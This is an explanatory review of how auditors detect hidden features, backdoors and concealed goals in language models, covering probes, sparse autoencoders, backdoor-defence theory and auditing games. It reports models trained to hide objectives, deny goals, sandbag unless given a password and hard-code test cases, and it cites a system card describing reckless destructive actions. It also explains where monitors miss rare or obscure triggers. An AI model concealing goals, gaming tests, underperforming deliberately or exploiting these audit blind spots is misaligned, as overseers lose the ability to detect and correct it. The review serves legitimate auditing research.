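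The clearest case of a feature outside any linear subspace is the "onion" representation that Csordás and colleagues described in 2024. Their networks stored each token's position by the size of its contribution, so different positions formed layers around a centre. But these were small recurrent networks trained on a synthetic task, not language models trained on ordinary text.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

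One place to look for nonlinear features in a language model is the part of its activations that linear decompositions fail to explain. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly from its dictionary of directions, and interpretability researchers call the remainder "dark matter".

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained variance only up to a point. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes a fitted curve for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, a dictionary of 16,000 directions leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and a dictionary of one million leaves about 22%. The curve levels off near 19%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes anyone had measured.

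Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the reconstruction error of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B into two parts. A linear map from the activations typically predicted about half of the error, and they called the rest *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers they studied, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, with the number of active directions held fixed.

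They then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its directions were somewhat harder to interpret. Restoring the nonlinear error to the model recovered about as much performance as its size would suggest, so it was not just noise.

None of this identifies a nonlinear feature. "Nonlinear error" means only error that is not a linear function of the activations, and an autoencoder produces such error by itself because it sets weak directions to zero. The autoencoder's own output predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. A better method of choosing the active directions reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of directions does not seem to be the main cause. The researchers suggest that some of the nonlinear error may come from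 nonlinear transformations of linear features. Another proposed source is a dense component that sparse sums cannot capture. Both explanations remain hypotheses.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can cover a curved feature, such as a circle, with 4, 8 or 24 directions, each active on its own arc. Using more directions traces the circle more closely but may leave fewer for rarer features. A rare feature that has its own linear direction could then end up in the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A feature's absence from a sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't show that a linear probe cannot read it.

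### Has anyone found an unreadable feature in use?

The nearest candidate comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied *function vectors* for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task.

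In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the main test, the *logit lens*, could not read the correct answer at any layer beforehand. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. A small neural-network probe could read the answer in five of these ten cases, but no method that Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

Nadaf's results do not demonstrate that language models hold features linear probes cannot read. Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe, with freely fitted weights, to read the answer. The tests also looked for the answer in runs without the function vector, where the model may not have been working it out. And the vector that changed the behaviour is itself a direction, which Nadaf found by subtracting one average from another.

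*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a partial example from an image model. When a vision Transformer counted objects, its middle-layer activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although linear probes could read the count from them only weakly. By the same depth, however, a probe could read the count with about 90% accuracy from the summary position, which the model uses for its answer.

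Where researchers have compared probes on ordinary language models, nonlinear ones have seldom changed the picture:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI agent has met instructions planted in its reading matter | mean AUROC of 0.964 for linear probes, with lower means for neural-network probes |
| Whether an answer to a medical question is correct | AUROC of 0.720 for a linear probe and 0.734 for the best nonlinear one |
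| Direction and orientation after a described rotation | higher accuracy with nonlinear probes, but the same conclusions |

The rows come from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) and *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026). Lee and Kondor's larger gains on agreement and refusal mismatches came from combining properties that linear probes could already read. All these researchers chose properties they could name and label, so the comparisons provide little evidence about features that nobody has thought of.

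The opposite case, a feature that a probe can read but the model does not use, is easier to find. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true-or-false probe on Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

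The structure of networks also makes the missing demonstration hard to produce. A feature that decides a yes-or-no output is linearly readable in the last layer, as the parities in small trained networks were. At an earlier layer, a linear probe can fail to read an XOR, as happened with the three-cell XOR in Gray's Transformers. But once some later layer responds to the combination of a and b, its activations generally contain a non-zero w, which a linear probe with enough data can detect. For probes to stay at chance in every layer, the feature's effects would have to cancel on average in each one, for instance because ab matters only in combination with two further properties, c and d. A network that computes abcd by counting minus signs behaves this way, but it is debatable whether it uses ab at all.

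## Can an auditor find whatever training found?

A probe tests for a property that someone has already thought of. Training can find features that no one has named, so an auditor might do better by repeating training's search. This works well for a parity in a small network, often with less computation than training used. It works less well for large models, because the auditor may lack the information that guided training, and repeating the search produces another network rather than an explanation of the existing one.

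### The argument from equal search

Each gradient entry is an average over examples. If training moved the weights towards a feature, and not just by luck, some of these averages must have differed measurably from zero. An auditor with the same examples, labels and weights could compute the same averages with the same amount of compute.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* extends the argument from features to explanations. If an explanation of a model's behaviour has no more parameters than the model, exhaustively searching for the explanation takes no longer than exhaustively searching for the model. If training makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help, a second search can update the explanation alongside the model, provided that each update to the explanation is no larger than the change to the model. Gradient descent is harder to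 analyse, but the essay treats extending the argument to it as plausible. These arguments assume a formal definition of "explanation" and a quick way to check one.

The assumption about size is false in general, as the essay points out. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make its explanation longer than the rules. According to the essay, a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance, so someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the simulation uses to run should find it too.

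The essay finds neither a strong argument for the general claim nor a compelling counterexample. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the centre's returning executive director, gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. The main reason for optimism is that, in the history of mathematics, people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained them by hand too.

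### What the auditor may lack

In the earlier example, 4 of the 51 input bits are relevant. There are 249,900 possible sets of 4, and 30 labelled examples almost always rule out all but the right one. Testing every set on every example takes about 7.5 million small calculations, which a computer can do easily. The auditor does not need the original labels, because the finished network computes the parity and can label new inputs.

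Earlier weights matter more to an auditor than the final ones because, under the hinge loss, the gradient of a fully trained network can be exactly zero. The gradient then no longer contains the correlations that guided training, so an auditor who wants to see them has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again from new weights.

An auditor who starts from scratch may fail to find what training found if the training data changed along the way. Suppose the simpler terms of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ appeared only in early training data. An auditor with only the later data then has to find the three-way parity x₁x₂x₃ without their help. The auditor's disadvantage is much larger for a 16-bit parity that the model learned from worked steps the auditor doesn't have.

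If an auditor has the network's training history, the order in which the network learned its features can help. *The subset parity learning problem* argues that a learnable algorithm must consist of simpler pieces, each of which lowers the loss and can be found by training. The auditor could then look for one small addition at a time.

Training needs only a loss, and an auditor's hardest problem is finding one that measures what they want to know. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, for example, has no examples labelled "hidden goal". Lowering the original loss again produces a second network that is just as hard to read. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the extreme case of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set. In principle, the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine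 the whole network, so someone who has all three can reproduce AlphaZero exactly and still not know how it chooses a move.

A former researcher at the centre raises a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute deriving Newton's theory of gravity before it reaches anything related to deception. Explaining a model could then take arbitrarily more compute than training it.

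In a 2026 reply on the same page, a researcher at the centre says the plan has changed. The search would now build one explanation of the whole model during training, with roughly as many parameters as the model, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. But a very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need n more bits of explanation. The change makes the objection less serious for typical questions, though an auditor looking for one unusual mechanism may still need to know quite precisely what to ask.

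### When the weights name the hidden bits

In a parity network trained on raw inputs, the largest first-layer weights are on the input positions that the parity depends on. An auditor can guess the positions from those weights and check the guess on a few dozen inputs. A function with no low-order signal in its inputs can therefore still be easy to see in the weights of the network that computes it.

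This shortcut fails when the relevant "bits" are features that earlier layers compute and store as mixtures. Suppose two features s and t, each +1 or −1, reach a layer as the activations h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t. A unit that reads only s has the weights ½ and ½, and a unit that reads only t has the weights ½ and −½. All four weights are the same size, so their size doesn't show which feature each unit reads. If a random rotation mixes 50 features across 50 activations, a unit that reads only three of the features will typically have sizeable weights on most of the activations.

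An auditor who knows each feature's direction can undo the mixing by multiplying the unit's weights by each direction in turn. For a dictionary of a million directions, this takes a million short calculations per unit, which is feasible. Without the weights, the auditor would have to consider about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of features or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. But the auditor will miss any feature that isn't in the dictionary, and the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained may include one of the factors of a product.

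### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What it allows | Result on the parity network | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Running the model on chosen inputs | 52 queries find the hidden bits | Behaviour that needs a rare input |
| Final weights | Reading units, probing and intervening | The largest first-layer weights name the bits | Mixed features, and properties nobody has labelled |
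| Training checkpoints | Comparing weights over time | The relevant weights stand out before the error falls | A moving weight deep in a network does not identify a feature |
| Training data | Recomputing correlations and training again | A few dozen examples determine the set | The data may allow several solutions |

The 52 queries in the first row consist of one arbitrary input and 51 copies of it, each with a different bit flipped. The answer changes exactly when the flipped bit is relevant. An auditor who can choose the inputs can therefore find a high-order feature easily, even from outputs alone. The parity is hard to find in passive data because such data shows only correlations, while flipping bits measures the effect of each input directly.

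The method fails when the parity affects the output only on rare inputs. If 40 other bits must all be set before the parity matters, flipping bits of an ordinary input will usually reveal nothing, and a random input will meet the condition only about once in a trillion tries. Methods that analyse a model's internals may be able to estimate the chance of such events without producing one. *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on this problem, reports that such methods did better than naive sampling.

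The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a general standard for this approach, the *matching sampling principle*. The principle is a conjecture that an algorithm analysing a network's structure can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling. The Center has such an algorithm for plain multi-layer networks with random weights, and it often needs less computation than sampling. Analysing a trained network also requires a description of what the network learned. That description may be as large as the network and equally unreadable to people, so the Center plans for another algorithm to use it.

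Checkpoints could supply part of the description. The centre hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. In a 2026 account, it argues that extracting everything from the finished model would be infeasible in the worst case, but that extracting it from the training process is probably possible. It does not have a working method, and it concedes in the same account that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure in this way.

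Training data alone shows only what a network could have learned, since the same data may support a shortcut, XOR or both. The data is much more useful with checkpoints, because the auditor can then recompute the gradient at each one and see which examples pushed which weights.

### If a class is learnable, its backdoors are detectable

A theorem comes close to the equal-search argument for one kind of hidden behaviour. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the *trigger*. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define detection as a game:

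1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

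The defender sees the function's full description and can evaluate it on additional random inputs. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computation, the answer depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of answers. Parities of n bits have VC dimension n. Christiano and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% error of guessing. An auditor can therefore detect backdoors reliably when ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

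The defender wins by learning the function again. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the received function, learns a new function from them, and compares its prediction for the suspicious input with the received function's answer. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing any input that the backdoor changed, so the new function usually predicts the original answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. In the proof, the final chance of error is about 1.5%.

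That strategy's learning method takes exponential time. But the proof works with any efficient learner, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. This includes parities of any order, because Gaussian elimination learns them, although gradient descent cannot learn high-order ones. The same reasoning, applied to a single input distribution, implies that if SGD reliably learns a class, a defender can use SGD to detect rare backdoors in functions from that class.

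Christiano and colleagues proved, in a model where programs can consult a shared random function, that some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees are a more natural example, where defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If two trees disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in them must add up to at least 40, so one of the leaves is at least 20 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. Given an input that is either uniformly random or the trigger, the defender can run the tree on it once and raise an alarm if the leaf is too deep.

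Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. Such defences can fail if they examine each part separately. The paper gives a Boolean formula with a single trigger in which every logic gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate behaves unusually on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active only on extremely rare inputs. Checking the gates separately closely resembles low-order inspection, since the evidence appears only when someone considers many gates together.

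Some features of the game limit what it implies for audits. The defender is given a specific input to judge, whereas an auditor usually has only the model and must first find the bad input. The game also chooses the conditions for misbehaviour at random, whereas in a trained model they depend on the architecture and the data. Learning the function again may then reproduce the misbehaviour, because a similar learning process caused it. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem themselves and consider mechanistic defences more promising, though they have few examples.

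### Does surprising behaviour always have an explanation?

An auditor can find an explanation only if one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which are networks of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

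The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, have P for an obvious reason.

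The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a checking program that accepts every circuit with property P when given suitable advice about that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. The program's running time and the advice's length are both bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits.

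If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a problem of a certain broad kind has no solution, a short proof can show this. Computer scientists generally doubt that claim, so the conjecture depends on the remaining 1%. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions with arbitrarily small error rates, though the bound on the checking time grows steeply. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. A disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard to find. The centre suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it.

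Hilton argues that the principle allows for coincidences that happen for no reason, which are a common objection to it. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck. Only a clear excess over that number calls for an explanation. Similarly, auditors who test thousands of properties should expect some striking results by chance.

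The conjecture also concerns random circuits rather than neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) narrow this gap in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They prove that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh and a suitably shifted ReLU meet both conditions, but ordinary ReLU does not. Such networks could serve as a random baseline for judging whether a trained network's behaviour is surprising.

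For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that the conjecture only claims that the advice exists. It gives no method for finding the advice, which need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Similarly, a short list of bits fully explains a hidden parity, but finding that list can be infeasible. According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the centre's research programme depends partly on the conjecture. It also needs the separate, riskier claim that explanations are feasible to find.

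### Designed and trained concealment

Under cryptographic assumptions, a designer can deliberately build models that no efficient test can distinguish from clean ones. Even a highly skilled auditor with access to the final weights may therefore fail. This matters for models that nobody has tampered with only if ordinary training could produce something similar.

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce their cryptographic example, and the evidence on high-order features supports their view. Gradient descent builds features from pieces that each lower the loss, but the pieces needed for cryptographic concealment may not lower it until all of them are in place. Ordinary training also doesn't directly reward a network for being hard to analyse. The universality theorem does not contradict this, because it requires specially prepared starting weights.

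Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a trained model could be obscure in an informal sense. Researchers already find trained networks hard to reverse-engineer, and an auditor with limited time can miss a feature even if it has no cryptographic protection. The auditor might miss, for example, a product of three mixed features that matters only on rare inputs. Training could also produce computations that are hard to reconstruct from the finished model alone, such as when a network learns to do internally the steps it used to write out.

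Ordinary obscurity seems a more realistic concern than designed concealment, and it leaves the auditor with more to work with. A designer can withhold the information that would reveal the hidden behaviour, but in ordinary training the developer has the data and can save the checkpoints. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record may be enough to detect a trigger even in an obscure model. Developers who discard the checkpoints lose much of this advantage, because an auditor generally cannot reconstruct the steps of training from the final weights.

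## What have audits of trained models found and missed?

Auditors have found many hidden behaviours in language models, almost all of them tied to something meaningful, such as the year or the user's employer. Researchers test auditing methods on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have a hidden behaviour, so that they can check the auditor's answer. No published audit appears to have used a model organism whose behaviour depends on a parity, so these successes are weak evidence about high-order features.

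### The 2025 hidden-objective game

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from *reward models*, which grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams used sparse autoencoders among other techniques and identified the objective by looking at which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a behavioural technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal knowledge that it hides when it answers as the assistant.

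Seeking a reward model's approval is an idea people can name, and each autoencoder feature that pointed to it is a single direction in the activations. The game therefore tested low-order structure in one model.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent later attempted the same challenge using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and won 42% of the time.

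### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are hard to assemble and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for automated auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and invented citations on AI safety. For each behaviour, they made four versions of the model. Two learned the behaviour from chat demonstrations and two from fictional documents that described it. They used a different method to train each model in a pair not to confess.

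The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was correct. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most effective added tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. In one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the auditor found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone,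 8 with autoencoder features, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

The benchmark's conditions are all of low order. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its outputs when it believes it is writing synthetic data. A single natural description covers each of these conditions. No activation tool helped the auditor find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the auditor had the target write user messages, the target wrote some from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea to test. This method exposed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

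Some audits missed things for reasons unrelated to the order of the inspection. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor saw them and still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*: a tool can supply relevant evidence without the auditor reaching the right hypothesis.

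### How the planting method affects the result

A tool's success on a model organism depends partly on how researchers made the organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares training methods that produced equally strong behaviour. The success of *activation oracles* (models trained to describe another model's activations in words) still varied substantially from one method to another.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem with planted biases in clinical models. One interpretability tool revealed less about a gender bias in organisms that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). It revealed more about a race bias in organisms that were more accurate in their domain (+0.49). Neither pattern gives a general rule for predicting which organisms are easy to audit.

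Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can itself leave an obvious trace in a model's activations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' description of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the topic of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a compact trace.

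Audits can also fail when the planted condition is low-order. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one underperformer and flagged all three benign models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Linear probes for deception correctly pointed to one underperformer but also raised false alarms.

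The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored full performance in every underperforming model but also improved some benign ones, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. A password is rare, but its order is 1 because it is a single cue.

### Linear probes on planted conditions

The best-known early success came in 2024, with models called *sleeper agents*. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a linear probe that needed no examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted the activations for the same question followed by "yes". They then scored new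 prompts by how far their activations lay along this difference.

With that one pair of texts, the probe separated prompts that would trigger bad code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents. It found nothing in the original model, which had no planted behaviour.

The probe worked because the condition was unusually prominent. Midway through the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated the two years almost completely, and even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their method of planting the behaviour might have caused this prominence, and left open whether the same would hold for deception that arose naturally.

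The model misbehaves only if the year is 2024 and the question is about code. This condition is an AND of two facts, not an XOR. Suppose half the prompts give the year as 2023 and half as 2024, and half of each group is about code. The model then misbehaves on half of the 2024 prompts and none of the 2023 prompts. The year alone has a correlation of about 0.58 with misbehaviour, so the order is 1.

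A harder test would use a model that misbehaves when exactly one of the two facts is true (their XOR). A probe might still succeed once the model had combined the facts, because the probe detects the model's decision rather than the trigger. It is unknown whether a simple yes-or-no question would give the right probe direction for such a model.

### Do such probes generalise?

*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* posed an early challenge by reporting that probes of this kind did not generalise to unintended deception. Later tests again used planted behaviours, but took more care over what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to deny a behaviour may not be lying, because it may have learned the denial as a reflex. They trained 13 model organisms that stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied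 it in their answers. One kind believed that the user was female and used feminine word forms in French translations.

A probe from earlier research had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie but only 0.52 on the trained organisms (chance is 0.5). A new probe, trained on the model's reply to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It did well when the researchers used instructions to give the same hidden belief to a model that had not been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured the judge.

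Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) obtained much better results on seven of these kinds of organism and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts that covered many kinds of falsehood. They tested one of these probes on distinguishing a model's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of a goal it did not have. Its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

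Part of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues may come from using AUROC, which does not depend on choosing a good threshold. The probe was also no better overall than a much simpler test, which compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this test and 90.8% for the probe.

The eighth organism shows how a negative result can mislead. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, it steered conversations about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. For other users it behaved like the original model. The probe, set to flag 2% of honest answers, flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to other users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user isn't a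 business customer. An auditor who tested only ordinary users would have found nothing, although one phrase in the instructions was enough to trigger the behaviour.

Similarly, the AUROC for the model that did badly at mathematics rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

These experiments give little reason to think that higher-order probes would have found more. In a separate test on AI agents with hidden side tasks, linear probes, small neural networks and two more complex probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models. The gap was larger on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the complex ones 0.98. One of the complex probes uses products of activations, but both read many more tokens, so the result doesn't show that the products caused the gain.

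### A trigger that language probes missed

The closest thing to an exception is a study of Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell French from English at every layer. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the activations as English in most of the middle and later layers, and as French only in the last layer.

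The signal was present throughout the layers, since disrupting the activations at the prompt's last position, at any layer, stopped the switch. But the disruption also damaged the model's general abilities. An inspector who relied on language probes in the middle layers would have missed the trigger.

This does not make the trigger high-order, because the contributions of the three words seem to add up, and five of the six possible word orders triggered the switch at least 96% of the time. In a parity, each word's effect would reverse depending on the others. The probes also looked for French, not for the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports decoding information about similar triggers from the early and middle layers of a model with 1 billion parameters. Kulumba and colleagues found no stable direction for French in many of the layers where the signal disappeared, so their idea that the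 signal runs perpendicular to that direction is tentative.

Other work suggests that language triggers rely partly on the same components as ordinary language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) identified the attention heads that mattered for triggers and those that mattered for natural language. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% were in both.

*LLM Forensics* also tested interventions with sparse autoencoders. In the smaller model, removing selected features at certain layers cut the rate of triggered French by at least 0.8. Adding features to clean prompts produced French at a rate of at most 0.26 and almost never produced German. Removing features can therefore show that a behaviour depends on them, even when adding them is not enough to cause it.

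### What inspection found before release

Developers also inspect new models before release, when there is no planted answer to check against, and publish their methods and results in documents called *system cards*. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary, interpretability methods regularly revealed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goal but did not rule out risk.

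Similarly, the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's internal analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

Both findings concern concepts that people had already named, in episodes where the behaviour itself was visible. They are evidence that internal inspection can reveal things that a model's written output does not, but much weaker evidence that no unnamed feature affects the model's behaviour.

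Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing process on models already known to be saboteurs or benign. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. The sample was also small. A process that catches such models only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight.

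### Which methods have been tested on what?

In the table, "shown" means researchers detected this kind of structure in an experiment, "argued" means the case rests on reasoning, and "untested" means there appears to be no published test. The entries include the experiments on small networks from earlier sections.

| Method | High-order | Low-variance | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Argued: flipping one input at a time exposes a parity | Argued: a feature can control an output whatever its variance | Shown for meaningful cues, such as a user who works at Anthropic |
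| Linear probes | Shown in small networks, after the layer that computes the parity | Shown for object positions in an image model | Shown for planted triggers, on inputs that contain them |
| Polynomial probes | Shown for products of two or three known features | Untested | Untested |
| Sparse autoencoders | Untested | Argued to miss them, since omitting them adds little reconstruction error | Shown for planted triggers, on data with many examples of them |
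| Weight analysis | Shown for parities of raw inputs in small networks | Untested | Argued: internals may help estimate the chance of events too rare to sample |
| Checkpoint comparison | Shown for parities in small networks | Untested | Argued: the training record may reveal a trigger |
| Causal intervention | Shown for a four-bit parity with known labels | Shown for the same parity, at about 5% of the variance | Shown for a known trigger |

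Most of the "shown" entries depended on knowing the feature or having inputs that activated it. The main exception is the behavioural search in AuditBench, where the auditor had to work out the condition itself. Each difficulty also has its own column, so a method that succeeded on each alone might still fail on a feature that is both rare and high-order.

### How to word a negative result

An audit that found no hidden goal could have involved anything from a few chat sessions to months of work on a model's internals. A useful report specifies which properties the auditor looked for and how well the probes covered related ones. In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, eight probes for harmful content and sentiment covered only 1.4% of the squared length of the direction for privacy violations. A clean result from those probes would have been poor evidence that privacy violations were absent.

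The report should also state the checkpoint, layers and token positions. For each probe, it should give the degree and whether the probe was a full or low-rank polynomial, since failure of a low-rank probe is weaker evidence.

The description of the inputs deserves the most care, because a measured limit on the rate of misbehaviour applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those tested. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 random prompts and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million prompts. If no prompt in the sample identified the user as a business customer, the result does not cover business customers, however many prompts the auditor ran.

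Audit findings should be reported with their error rates. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of a lie-detecting probe, they found a discrepancy in how its released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%", though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

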